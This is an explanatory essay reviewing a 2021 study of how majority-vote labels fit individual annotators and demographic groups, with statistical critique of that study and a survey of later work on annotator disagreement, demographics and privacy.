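# Majority-vote labels and minority annotator views in Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021)

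## How do several people's labels become one, and what can be lost?

Data annotation means labelling examples so that developers can use them to train or test a computer program. An annotator might mark an online post as hateful or not, or a product review as positive or negative. A program called a classifier learns from these labels to predict the labels of new examples. Dataset makers usually ask several annotators to label each item, then merge their answers into a single aggregated label. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) asked whether that single label matches the judgments of all the dataset's annotators equally well. The question matters most for subjective tasks, such as judging whether a joke is offensive, because careful people can disagree on them without either being mistaken.

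Dataset makers ask several people to label each item because any one of them may make a mistake. Online marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where anyone can take on small paid jobs, made labels cheap, but the workers often lack expertise or interest. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) worked out when it is worth buying more labels for an item that already has one, and their analysis is still a good argument for doing so.

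### Voting, averaging and adjudication

Majority vote keeps the answer that most annotators gave. Averaging takes the mean of numerical ratings, such as ratings on a scale from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive). It can produce a value nobody chose. Two ratings of −2 and two of +2 average to 0, the same as four neutral ratings. In adjudication, one person, usually an expert and often an author of the study, decides the disputed items. Some projects combine methods. *CroissantMiner* (2026), a project on extracting dataset descriptions from research papers, collected 9,595 ratings, took the majority answer where one existed, and left the 140 cases without a majority to a senior author.

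In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 hate-speech datasets. They counted 48 that used a simple majority rule, 27 that brought in extra annotators from outside the original pool and eight that settled disputes in meetings. Nine discarded the disputed items, which also removed the hard cases. Where each annotator saw only part of the data, most datasets had just two annotators per item. A majority vote cannot settle a disagreement between two people, so it has to be handled another way.

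### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose an item has one right answer and each of three annotators errs 20% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% for a single annotator. With five annotators, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

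If each annotator is right with probability *p*, a three-person majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). For larger odd numbers of annotators, Sheng and colleagues likewise add up the probabilities of every outcome in which right answers outnumber wrong ones. The gain depends on how accurate the individual annotators are. If each is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time. At 90%, the majority reaches 97.2%, and an eleventh annotator would add little. The gain also depends on how similar the annotators' accuracies are. If three annotators are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, their majority is right 80% of the time, so the dataset maker would do better to use the best annotator's labels alone. This is the argument for expert adjudication, but it requires knowing who the best annotator is.

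The French mathematician Condorcet published the underlying result in 1785 as an argument about voting, and philosophers and economists now call it and its descendants jury theorems. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann set out its two premises, that each voter is right more than half the time and that the voters' chances of being right are independent. They think independence fails easily, because voters share evidence that can mislead them all at once. Similarly, in labelling, a sarcastic post that looks sincere out of context will fool most annotators, and asking more of them will not help.

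Now suppose there is no right answer. In a large pool of annotators, 20% find a certain kind of joke offensive, 80% do not, and neither side has misread anything. Each joke goes to three annotators drawn at random. The minority view becomes the label only if at least two of the three hold it, which has a 10.4% chance. With five annotators per joke the chance is 5.8%, and with seven it is 3.3%. These figures come from the earlier formula with *p* set at 0.2. Sheng and colleagues had already noted that when *p* is below one half, each increase in the number of labellers makes the result worse. Adding annotators to reduce random error therefore also makes a minority view less likely to become the label.

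The raw answers, by contrast, are more likely to include the minority view as the panel grows. A panel of three includes at least one person from the minority 48.8% of the time, and a panel of five does so 67.2% of the time. A dataset maker who pays for more annotators therefore collects more evidence of the minority view, but also deletes more of it by keeping only the majority label.

The two calculations rest on different assumptions about why people disagree. In the first, disagreement is error scattered around one right answer, while in the second it is a stable difference of view. The votes on a single item can't show which assumption is correct, since a lone dissenter looks the same in either case. Dietrich and Spiekermann make the first assumption explicit for jury theorems, in which an objectively correct alternative exists and the purpose of the vote is to find it rather than to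 represent people's views fairly.

In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue that the field erases real differences in perspective by treating disagreement as noise by default. Their objection has merit, but some disagreement is noise. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time. An annotator who contradicts herself on an item has no stable view of it for a majority vote to suppress. Any real set of labels contains both noise and differences in perspective, in proportions that vary by task.

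More sophisticated aggregation has the same problem if it still assumes that each item has one true label. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 jointly estimates each item's true label and each annotator's error rates, and gives more weight to reliable annotators. Xu and Jurgens point out that such methods attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators. Someone who consistently holds a minority view will tend to be rated unreliable, and will then have less influence than in a simple majority vote.

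### Measuring how well an annotator matches the majority

To find out whom the aggregated label leaves behind, one can compare each annotator's answers with the majority labels on the same items. The obvious measure is the share of items on which the two agree. It misleads when one answer is rare, because two people who both say "not hateful" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time, whatever they think of the few posts that matter. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

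kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each side kept its own share of positive labels but assigned them to items at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

Suppose the majority and one annotator each mark 10 of 100 posts as hateful, and 4 of those posts are the same. Each marks 6 posts that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 84. They agree on 4 + 84 posts, so observed agreement is 88%. By chance, both would mark a post 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would leave it unmarked 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. If both had marked 50 posts and still agreed on 88, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.76. An annotator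 who marked nothing would agree with the majority in the first example on 90 posts but have a kappa of 0.

The low kappa reflects a real difference, since the annotator marked only four of the majority's ten hateful posts, but it rests on very few items. If the two had agreed on seven hateful posts instead of four, kappa would have doubled to 0.67. When a label is rare, a low kappa needs to be checked against the underlying counts before it is interpreted as a clash of views.

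Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, their audit of how researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language, report their annotation. When team members recorded whether papers stated their annotators' country of origin, they agreed 88.7% of the time, yet Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was slightly below zero. The team attributed the negative value to the fact that hardly any papers gave this information, rather than to substantive disagreement.

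### What a released dataset lets its users check

People outside the project need each annotator's answers to do such a calculation. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels at which dataset makers release their labels, from least to most informative.

Prabhakaran and colleagues write that dataset releases most often contain only the aggregated label, as in a large collection of abusive tweets that Founta and colleagues published in 2018. A user can train and test a classifier on such a release but cannot tell whether the annotators were unanimous or split two to one.

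Other dataset makers release the distribution of labels for each item, such as the percentage of annotators who called a comment toxic. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, did this in 2018. Users can then pick out the contested items, but they can't tell whether the same people dissent each time. If the same three annotators labelled six posts and split two to one on each, the published percentages would be the same whether each annotator was outvoted twice, which looks like ordinary noise or passing differences of judgement, or one annotator was outvoted all six times.

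Annotator-level labels give each person's separate answers under an anonymous identifier, as in a corpus of posts from the social network Gab that Kennedy and colleagues labelled for hate speech. A user can compute kappa for every annotator, look for clusters of people who vote alike, or merge the labels again under a different rule. The user cannot learn who the outvoted annotators are.

To let users test whether the majority label fits one group worse than another, the release must also include sociodemographic information about the annotators, such as their self-reported race, gender, age or politics. This information shows whether the pool contained enough members of a group to run that test. Díaz and colleagues released it in 2018 for a dataset on sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text. Prabhakaran and colleagues concede that such details are hard to share responsibly, and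 in a small pool a few of them together might identify a person.

Few datasets are released with both individual ratings and details about the annotators. Wang and colleagues found no annotator demographics for 78 of their 135 hate-speech datasets. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a study of polarization among annotators, lists as a limitation of its analysis that researchers often publish only aggregated labels or omit annotators' characteristics. A project can, however, publish one label per item for convenience and still keep the individual ratings. The *CroissantMiner* team released majority labels along with every pseudonymized rating and each annotator's role, experience and workload.

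### Recording opinions or applying a rule

Whether a single label loses anything worth keeping depends on what the annotators were asked to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two aims in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Descriptive labelling records what people think, much as a survey does, and a majority vote defeats its purpose. Prescriptive labelling asks annotators to set their own opinions aside and apply one written rule. A social media company that needs a classifier to enforce its content policy wants prescriptive labels, so that the policy is applied the same way to every post.

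One experiment tested how much instructions affect agreement between annotators. Sixty annotators, split at random into three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to answer whether it met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question about criteria with only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for more than two annotators, was 0.20 for the group giving personal opinions, 0.78 for the group with full guidelines and 0.15 for the control group. The detailed guidelines raised agreement, but people given only the short definition disagreed about as much as those giving their personal opinions.

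A detailed rule makes the assumption behind the favourable arithmetic reasonable again, because it gives most items a right answer. An annotator who dissents has probably misapplied the rule, and a vote or an expert can correct the mistake. If many annotators dissent, the rule may be unclear and need rewriting. For example, in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), trained native speakers sorted tweets according to Twitter's policy on hateful conduct, and the first author reviewed every tweet that at least one of them had marked as hateful. A lone dissenter could therefore trigger a review, though the outcome still depended on the policy.

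High agreement among 20 people with the same guidelines shows that they read the guidelines alike, not that the rule is fair. Röttger and colleagues warn that whoever writes the rule chooses which belief to encode, and may disregard minority beliefs before any annotator has voted. Guidelines also have gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgement. The advantage of a written rule is that outsiders can read it and object to it, but the guidelines are often missing. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found usable ones for only 34.1% of the 2,667 annotation tasks in their audit.

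## What did the 2021 study measure, and how strong are its results?

Prabhakaran and colleagues published their study in November 2021 as a six-page paper at a workshop on linguistic annotation. They took three existing datasets that included every annotator's answers, worked out the majority label for each item, and measured how closely each annotator's answers matched the majority labels. They then checked whether some groups of annotators matched them less closely than others.

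### Three datasets and eight yes/no tasks

The datasets differ greatly in their number of annotators and in how much each annotator labelled. The averages in the last two columns are calculated from the published totals.

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Answers | Answers per item | Answers per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab hate speech | 27,665 | 18 | 86,529 | 3.1 | 4,807 |
| Sentiment | 14,071 | 1,481 | 59,240 | 4.2 | 40 |
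| GoEmotions | 58,011 | 82 | 211,225 | 3.6 | 2,576 |

The Gab annotators marked posts as hateful or not. In GoEmotions, annotators tagged Reddit comments with any of 28 emotion labels. Prabhakaran and colleagues kept the six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman treats as basic (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise) and made each a separate yes/no question. An annotator who tagged a comment with annoyance but not anger therefore counts as having found no anger in it, even if she read it much as someone who chose anger did. For sentiment, they reduced a five-point scale to positive or negative, though they concede that five points would be better. They do not say where they put a neutral rating of 0, which fits neither answer.

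The comparison between groups depends entirely on the sentiment data, whose origin is the hardest to trace. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite as their source a 2018 paper that shares an author with their own. In that paper, *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues tested whether 15 sentiment programs treat old age less favourably than youth. They took sentences from a community of older bloggers who wrote about ageing, replaced "old" with "young", and found that the programs were 66% more likely to score the "young" version as positive. To find where such bias comes from, they also retrained a classifier on tweets, including 13,781 that contained "old" or "young". A program had labelled those tweets from their emoticons.

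The 2018 paper shows that the texts are about age, but it doesn't describe any human annotators or a set of 14,071 labelled items. That total is close to the 13,781 tweets about age, and in 2020 Díaz also released a survey of 1,483 annotators aged 50 or over, two more than the sentiment data list. Older adults therefore most likely labelled texts about ageing. If so, the study compares racial groups only among older people and on one sensitive subject, and its results generalise less widely than a reader would expect if they pictured a general crowd rating everyday text.

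### How closely did individuals match the majority?

Prabhakaran and colleagues defined each item's majority label as the answer given by at least half of its annotators. They then computed Cohen's kappa between each annotator's answers and the majority labels on the items that annotator had labelled. When four annotators split two against two, both answers qualify as the majority label, and the paper gives no rule for breaking the tie.

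If majority labels fitted everyone about equally well, the annotators' kappas would be close together. They were fairly close for joy and somewhat close for sadness, but for disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. For sentiment, more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators had what the authors call very low agreement. They give no cut-off for that count, and elsewhere they use the same phrase for anything from 0 to 0.4. They plot the scores of the 18 hate-speech annotators but give no comparable count.

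These results support the modest claim that a majority label matches some annotators' judgments much better than others'. The exact counts are less reliable, as readers can work out from the published figures.

The study scores each annotator against a majority vote that includes her own answer, which can inflate her score. If three annotators labeled every item by tossing a coin, each would lose the vote only when the other two both landed on the opposite side, which happens a quarter of the time. She would therefore agree with the majority on 75% of items, and because chance agreement is 50%, her kappa would be 0.5. With four coin-tossers and random tie-breaking, kappa would still be about 0.38. The average annotator in the sentiment data scored around 0.4, with about four ratings per text, which is hardly better than coin-tossing if positive and negative answers were about equally common.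 Leaving each annotator's answer out of the majority used to score her would remove the problem and lower most of the scores, so the published figures probably understate how poorly majority labels matched the annotators.

Chance also affects these scores, because the sentiment annotators gave only 40 answers each on average. If every annotator had the same underlying kappa of 0.4 and both answers were equally common, kappas computed from 40 texts would scatter around 0.4 with a standard deviation of about 0.15, and roughly a quarter of the annotators would fall below 0.3 by chance. The actual standard deviation was larger, about 0.26, so some annotators probably did differ from others. But the figure of 450 must include many people who scored low only because of the texts they happened to get.

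The GoEmotions annotators each labelled thousands of comments, which is enough for a reliable kappa on common emotions. For a rare emotion, a kappa over 2,576 comments may still depend on a few dozen of them. A low score may also mean only that an annotator prefers the label for a similar emotion. The paper does not list how often annotators used each emotion label, so a reader can't judge how much of the low agreement on disgust comes from its rarity.

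### Did the majority fit some groups worse than others?

Prabhakaran and colleagues compared demographic groups only in the sentiment data, the one dataset of the three with sociodemographic information. They also note that many of its annotators had agreed poorly with the majority. They grouped annotators by race (Asian, Black and White), gender (male and female) and politics (conservative, moderate and liberal), and left out any group with fewer than 50 members.

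Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz ran separate one-way analyses of variance on the annotators' kappas for race, gender and politics. Each analysis produces a ratio, F, which compares the variation between group averages with the variation within groups. A large F is unlikely to arise by chance. Kappas differed significantly by race (F(2, 2387) = 3.77, p = 0.02). White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, and a follow-up test found that this difference was also significant (p = 0.03). Differences by gender and politics were not significant, although moderates averaged 0.42 and liberals 0.38, a gap almost as wide as the one between White and Black annotators.

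Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) did not test whether majority votes on hate speech under-represent Black annotators, though it is easy to come away from the paper believing they did. When they mention hate speech in their discussion of groups, they are citing earlier work in which feminist and anti-racist activists labelled posts differently from crowd workers. Their own hate-speech result concerns 18 individuals, and their rule about groups of fewer than 50 would have excluded any group drawn from those 18.

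How much weight can the racial difference bear? The calculations that follow are not in the paper but use its published figures. The gap of 0.05 is about 0.19 standard deviations, since scores within each group had a standard deviation of 0.26 or 0.27. If one picked a White and a Black annotator at random, the White annotator would have the higher kappa about 55% of the time, assuming roughly bell-shaped scores. The share of the variation in agreement that goes with race is

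(2 × 3.77) / (2 × 3.77 + 2387) = 0.003, or about 0.3%.

Nearly all the variation is between people of the same race. Racial groups could still differ widely on particular texts despite such close averages, but the study did not break the results down by text.

The evidence that the gap exists is also weak. Running three independent tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 gives a 14% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.017. The p-value for race, calculated from F, is about 0.023, which is above that threshold. The correction is strict, and a researcher who had named race beforehand as the comparison of interest could reasonably skip it. But Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz framed their question around social groups in general.

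The test for racial differences also appears to include too many observations. The reported 2,387 should equal the number of observations minus the number of groups, so with three groups there were 2,390 observations. But the dataset has only 1,481 annotators, and each should supply one kappa. Prabhakaran and colleagues do not explain the other 900 or so. If some annotators were counted more than once, the test treated repeated information as new and made the result look more certain than it was. If race had accounted for the same share of the variation among 1,481 people, F would have been about 2.3 and p about 0.10, which is not significant by any usual standard. There may be a legitimate explanation for the extra observations, but without one, the racial difference is best treated as a possible effect that merits further study.

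### Dissent or carelessness?

Inattention could explain why some annotators matched the majority badly. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz expect some low scores from people who labelled noisily or misunderstood the task, but they argue that random carelessness would not make agreement vary by group, and they found that agreement did vary. This argument is weak because the group difference they found was small and uncertain. Carelessness may also differ between groups, for instance if one group did more of its work on small screens or late at night.

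Better evidence would come from checking whether dissenters agree with one another, because people who share a view depart from the majority in the same direction, while careless people's answers scatter. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, built a statistical model on this idea. It assumes that each item has a separate true label for each group of annotators, and that each annotator has some probability of reporting her group's label on any item. Otherwise she "spams", which here covers honest mistakes as well as cheating, and answers according to her own habits. A program uses the answers and group memberships to estimate the group labels and each annotator's reliability together. An annotator who disagrees with the majority but agrees with her own group keeps a good reliability score, which she would not under Dawid and Skene's method.

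The researchers tested NUTMEG on simulated data so that they would know the right answers. They created 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in the other, and had them label 500 items with five answers each. As they raised the share of items on which the groups disagreed, majority vote and four other standard methods recovered the smaller group's labels less often. NUTMEG recovered most of them with little loss of accuracy on the larger group's labels. Its estimates of individual reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, its closest predecessor. When the average rate of spam rose from zero to 25%, accuracy on the smaller group's labels fell by about four percentage points.

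NUTMEG needs enough annotators from the group in question. In a further simulation, with groups disagreeing on 20% of items and a spam rate of 10%, a group that made up 30% of the annotators needed only five answers per item, counting everyone's answers, for NUTMEG to get 92% of that group's labels right. A group that made up 10% would have needed more than 15. Copying the larger group's label every time would already score about 80%, so 92% is less impressive than it sounds. Smaller groups need more answers per item because random assignment often misses them. If a tenth of the pool belongs to a group and each item goes to five people at random, 59% of items reach nobody from that group. With 15 people, 21% still reach nobody. Ivey and colleagues therefore advise dataset makers to recruit enough people from each group they care about, which is cheaper than buying more answers from a pool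 recruited without regard to group.

The results on real labels were mixed. Classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgments of politeness better than those trained on majority labels or on the raw answers. For offensiveness, Ivey and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods. They suspect that the groups did not differ systematically on offensiveness, because much of the disagreement concerned questions such as whether swearing makes an encouraging remark offensive.

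NUTMEG would be of limited help with the 2021 results. It assumes that everyone in a group shares one view of each item, so a thoughtful annotator who disagrees with her own group looks like a spammer. Most of the disagreement in the sentiment data was between people of the same race. NUTMEG also overestimates disagreement between groups that rarely disagree, which is a problem when the suspected difference is tiny.

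### What the authors recommended, and the risk to annotators

Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that dataset makers release each annotator's labels, preferably under anonymous identifiers, so that users can decide whether and how to merge them. They also recommend releasing sociodemographic information about annotators where dataset makers can do so responsibly. Finally, they ask dataset makers to document how they recruited and chose annotators, how they assigned items to them, and what they did to make the pool diverse.

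The weaknesses of the group test do not undermine the case for releasing annotator-level labels. That case depends only on the finding that annotators differ, and nobody can tell whether a dissenter was careless or sincere without her individual answers. A user who had those answers could also check the doubts raised above about ties, self-counted votes and unlucky batches of texts in an afternoon.

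*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with the 2021 study, develops that study's request for documentation further. It sets out questions for dataset makers to answer at each stage, from wording the task and selecting annotators to releasing and maintaining the data. It starts from the observation that crowd workers are not interchangeable, and that who works on a platform depends on who finds the work convenient. More than 60% of annotators in the United States are women, while in most other countries most are men.

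They also give a reason not to rely on race and gender alone. In one project on images that gang-involved young people in Chicago had posted to Twitter, people with ties to the community labelled the images very differently from trained graduate students in social work. The two groups differed in local knowledge, which a standard demographic form would miss. Even a complete record of an annotator's answers may not reflect her opinions. Díaz and colleagues describe workers who try to guess what the client would say when an item is ambiguous. Workers have a reason to do this, since 94% of those in one survey had had work rejected or gone unpaid for it.

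Publishing more about annotators makes it easier to identify them. In the sentiment data, two annotators described themselves as Middle Eastern, four as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and one as non-binary. An anonymous identifier gives the non-binary annotator little protection, because anyone who knows they took part can look for the single matching row and read every answer they gave. The risk is greater in small pools. The Gab data had 18 annotators, and three racial groups, two genders and three political positions make 18 combinations, so many annotators could be the only person in theirs. In a hate-speech dataset, the exposed answers would include which attacks on which people an annotator did not find hateful.

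A dataset maker can reduce the risk of annotators being identified by publishing only broad categories, or by sharing personal details only with researchers who sign an agreement. Merging or deleting very small groups also reduces the risk, but it hides the people a majority vote is most likely to override. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz had to drop such groups from their analysis for lack of data. Recruiting more members of a small group would provide more data for analysis and make each member harder to identify.

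### What has changed in reporting since 2021

The best evidence on uptake comes from the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, which drew its annotation tasks from 1,603 papers at the main conferences on language processing. They checked a language model against 72 hand-coded tasks, then used it to extract what each paper reported. The share of tasks with each kind of annotator information changed as follows.

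| Information reported | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Papers went from almost never reporting annotators' age and gender to occasionally reporting them. The jump in reporting of education is less informative than it looks, because the audit counted a paper as reporting education whenever it described its annotators as experts. The audit had no category for race, the one attribute for which the 2021 study found a difference. The true reporting rates may be even lower, because the team searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned annotation, and such papers probably describe it more carefully than most.

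Reporting in general was already improving before the 2021 study appeared, and the conferences adopted a checklist on responsible research in 2022, so one cannot credit the study with the increase. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no large jump after the checklist, and the improvement slowed afterward. They also caution that demands for demographic detail should not push researchers to collect sensitive information that a task does not need.

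The audit recorded what papers reported about their annotators but did not check whether projects released annotator-level labels, as the study mainly recommended, so uptake of that recommendation remains unmeasured. The audit's closest measure is the number of tasks that kept the spread of annotators' answers as the final label, which was three of 766 in 2018–2021 and 11 of 1,901 in 2022–2025.

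## Have later studies found that majority votes leave some groups out?

Later researchers have had better data than Prabhakaran and colleagues, whose one racial gap was small and rested on a doubtful test. Most of them have asked slightly different questions, however. Three claims about groups of annotators are easy to run together:

- One group gives higher ratings than another on average, for instance by marking more posts as sexist.
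- One group agrees with the majority label less than another does.
- Knowing someone's group helps to predict the label that person will give.

Later studies repeat the 2021 test only if they compare how often each group agrees with the majority label. Groups may also differ in their average labels, or knowing an annotator's group may help predict their labels, but each of these three findings can be true without the others. If men and women each mark 40 of 100 posts as sexist but have only 20 of those posts in common, their averages are identical, yet a vote dominated by men would miss half of the posts that women marked. If the majority marks 40 posts, one group marks 30 of those, and another marks all 40 and ten more, the two groups' averages differ by 20 posts, but each group disagrees with the majority on ten. Finally, if 30% of one group and 45% of another find a joke offensive, the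 best guess for any member of either group is still "not offensive", so knowing the group doesn't improve the prediction.

### Conversations that every annotator rated

The best data for comparing groups come from DICES, which Aroyo and colleagues, including Prabhakaran and Díaz, released in 2023. Its DICES-350 subset contains 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. A demographically varied group of 123 people rated the safety of the chatbot's replies in all 350 conversations, for a total of 43,050 ratings.

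This design avoids two weaknesses of the 2021 test. An annotator's own answer is only one of 123 votes, so it hardly inflates her agreement with the majority. With 350 ratings per person, chance would make the kappas vary by about 0.05, compared with 0.15 in the sentiment data. But 123 people are too few to show whether a racial gap as small as the 2021 one exists. If individuals varied about as much as they did in 2021, a study would need roughly 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

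Homan and colleagues, several of whom helped to make DICES, analysed its ratings with multilevel models, which estimate group differences while allowing for some conversations being worse than others and some raters being stricter. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, report that Homan's team found differences between people with different combinations of characteristics, particularly race and gender. This finding does not establish how often the majority outvotes any group.

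Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, came closer to addressing that question. They compared the majority vote within each gender, age, education and race group with the majority vote of the whole pool. The 2021 study scored annotators individually, so this is not an exact repeat, but they did examine whose judgment the majority label overrides.

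To make the differences readable, Oesterling and colleagues listed concepts, such as a user asking for advice or a chatbot changing the subject, and had a language model mark which ones each conversation contained. They then fitted short rules that reproduce a group's labels. Each rule names concepts that together make a conversation unsafe, and a conversation that fits no rule counts as safe. They call such a set of rules an annotator policy model. Removing the rules that a group shares with the whole pool leaves those distinctive of the group.

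In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot answered kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials judged this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another, college-educated annotators, unlike those with a high school education or less, objected when the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Most groups had distinctive rules that identified conversations the group called unsafe but the whole pool called safe. A program trained on the majority labels would learn to treat those conversations as safe. The rules explained less of the disagreement for women, White annotators, Gen Z and college graduates, because these were the largest groups in their categories and their views already shaped the majority.

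Some of these splits must be due to chance. If 45% of people in general would call a conversation unsafe, then 25 people drawn at random would produce an "unsafe" majority 31% of the time. Oesterling and colleagues refitted a related kind of model 1,000 times on random subsets of the data and found that most of its estimates were stable, though some for racial groups were less so. Fitting rules to random groups of the same size would be a stricter check. The rules can also mark a conversation unsafe but never safe, so they would not reveal when a group that finds less harm than the majority is outvoted.

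Not every outvoted rating reflects a difference in values. Oesterling's team fitted rules to individual annotators and found that some had judged the whole conversation, including the user's provocations, instead of just the chatbot. Others thought changing the subject was too weak a response to a harmful remark, and the instructions were unclear on this point. The team claim no causal link between demographic identity and views on safety, and they warn against using group results to predict an individual's decisions.

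### Do demographics predict individual labels?

Other researchers have tried to make that prediction, mostly without success. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group information helps a program predict 5,002 annotators' judgments of toxic comments. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average also holds for its members. The researchers gave their program a separate component for each annotator, then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled annotators among the groups at random.

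The true groups did no better than random ones. For women, the program scored 62.23 without group components, 62.25 with the true groups and 62.41 with random groups, on a scale where 100 is perfect. No difference was statistically significant for any group. But the program had already learned from each annotator's own labels, which may contain the information her group would have added. The team did not test race.

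*Beyond Demographics*, by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), fills both gaps. They trained Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model, on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators from five datasets, which covered intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety (DICES-350) and sentiment (the data from the 2021 study). One version of the model received only the text. The other three also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, an anonymous identifier for the annotator, or both. The team trained each version 30 times to separate real differences from chance.

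When the model predicted how annotators in its training data would rate new texts, demographics helped a little and the annotator's identifier helped much more. Adding demographics to the identifier made no substantial difference. For annotators outside the training data, demographics gave negligible gains on all five datasets.

Demographics carry little information about unfamiliar annotators, but they did help with familiar ones. Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data with annotators who shared a common combination. The gains were largest for annotators with unique combinations and neither consistent nor substantial for the others. A unique combination identifies one person, so the model had mostly learned to recognise individuals.

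The same paper partly shows who labelled the sentiment data. All 20 annotator profiles it lists for that dataset describe people aged 50 or over. The ten most common profiles all describe White people and cover 655 of the 1,481 annotators, or 44%.

The evidence is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings but identifiers made them worse. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the datasets or the design of the programs may explain the conflict.

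Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, measured how much of the variation in labels comes from the texts. They used English and Spanish tweets, each labelled by six people as sexist or not. Their statistical model estimates an effect for each demographic characteristic and a separate baseline for each tweet and annotator. The shares below are calculated from the variances they report.

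| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between tweets | 33.72 | 79% |
| Differences between annotators, after allowing for demographics | 5.54 | 13% |
| Differences between languages | 0.30 | 1% |
| Unpredictability of a single label | 3.29 | 8% |

Mohammadi and colleagues write that demographics account for 8% of the variance, but this seems to be a mistake. The 8% is the variance left after accounting for tweets, annotators and languages, and in this type of model that remainder is fixed at π²/3, or 3.29, whatever the annotators' backgrounds. The table gives no share for demographics. It does show that differences between tweets account for far more of the variance than differences between annotators.

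They estimated large average differences between groups, but larger differences between tweets. They put the odds that a Black annotator called a tweet sexist at 5.5 times those of a White annotator, and the odds for annotators in Africa at 0.06 times those for Europeans. A tweet one standard deviation above average had about 330 times the odds of an average tweet. The two group effects also work in opposite directions, so neither figure means much alone. A Black annotator living in Africa would have about 0.3 times the odds of an otherwise similar White European.

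Men and women did not differ significantly in how often they called tweets sexist. Yet the men's majority label matched the women's on only 74% of tweets. With six annotators per tweet, each majority comes from only a few people, so chance probably explains much of the disagreement. Still, similar rates do not prove that two groups object to the same tweets.

### When does group membership matter?

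Members of a group may judge most texts as everyone else does but differ sharply on texts about their own group. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) note that the comments they studied covered toxicity in general, and they expect information about annotators' groups to help more when the texts concern those groups. They cite work by Goyal and colleagues in which LGBTQ annotators tended to find homophobic content more toxic.

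Maurer and colleagues looked for such patterns in four datasets of harmful language. They combined annotators' known characteristics with more than 300 features of each text, such as the number of slurs, and used a method that pushes weak effects towards zero. In two of the datasets, one on hate speech and one on offensiveness, some annotator characteristics mattered, but only in combination with features of the text. In the offensiveness data, for example, hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. In D3CODE, a dataset of comments rated by people in many countries, the team found a hint that women gave higher ratings to comments containing slurs related to prostitution.

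They are right to be tentative about these combinations, because when they split D3CODE's annotators at random into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. In the hate-speech data, Hindu annotators seemed to react differently to texts with slang, misspellings or non-Latin characters, but the team traced this to which texts each annotator happened to receive. They don't compare the sizes of their effects because the variables are on different scales. They advise sending comments with slurs aimed at women to many women of different backgrounds, and this advice doesn't depend on the exact sizes.

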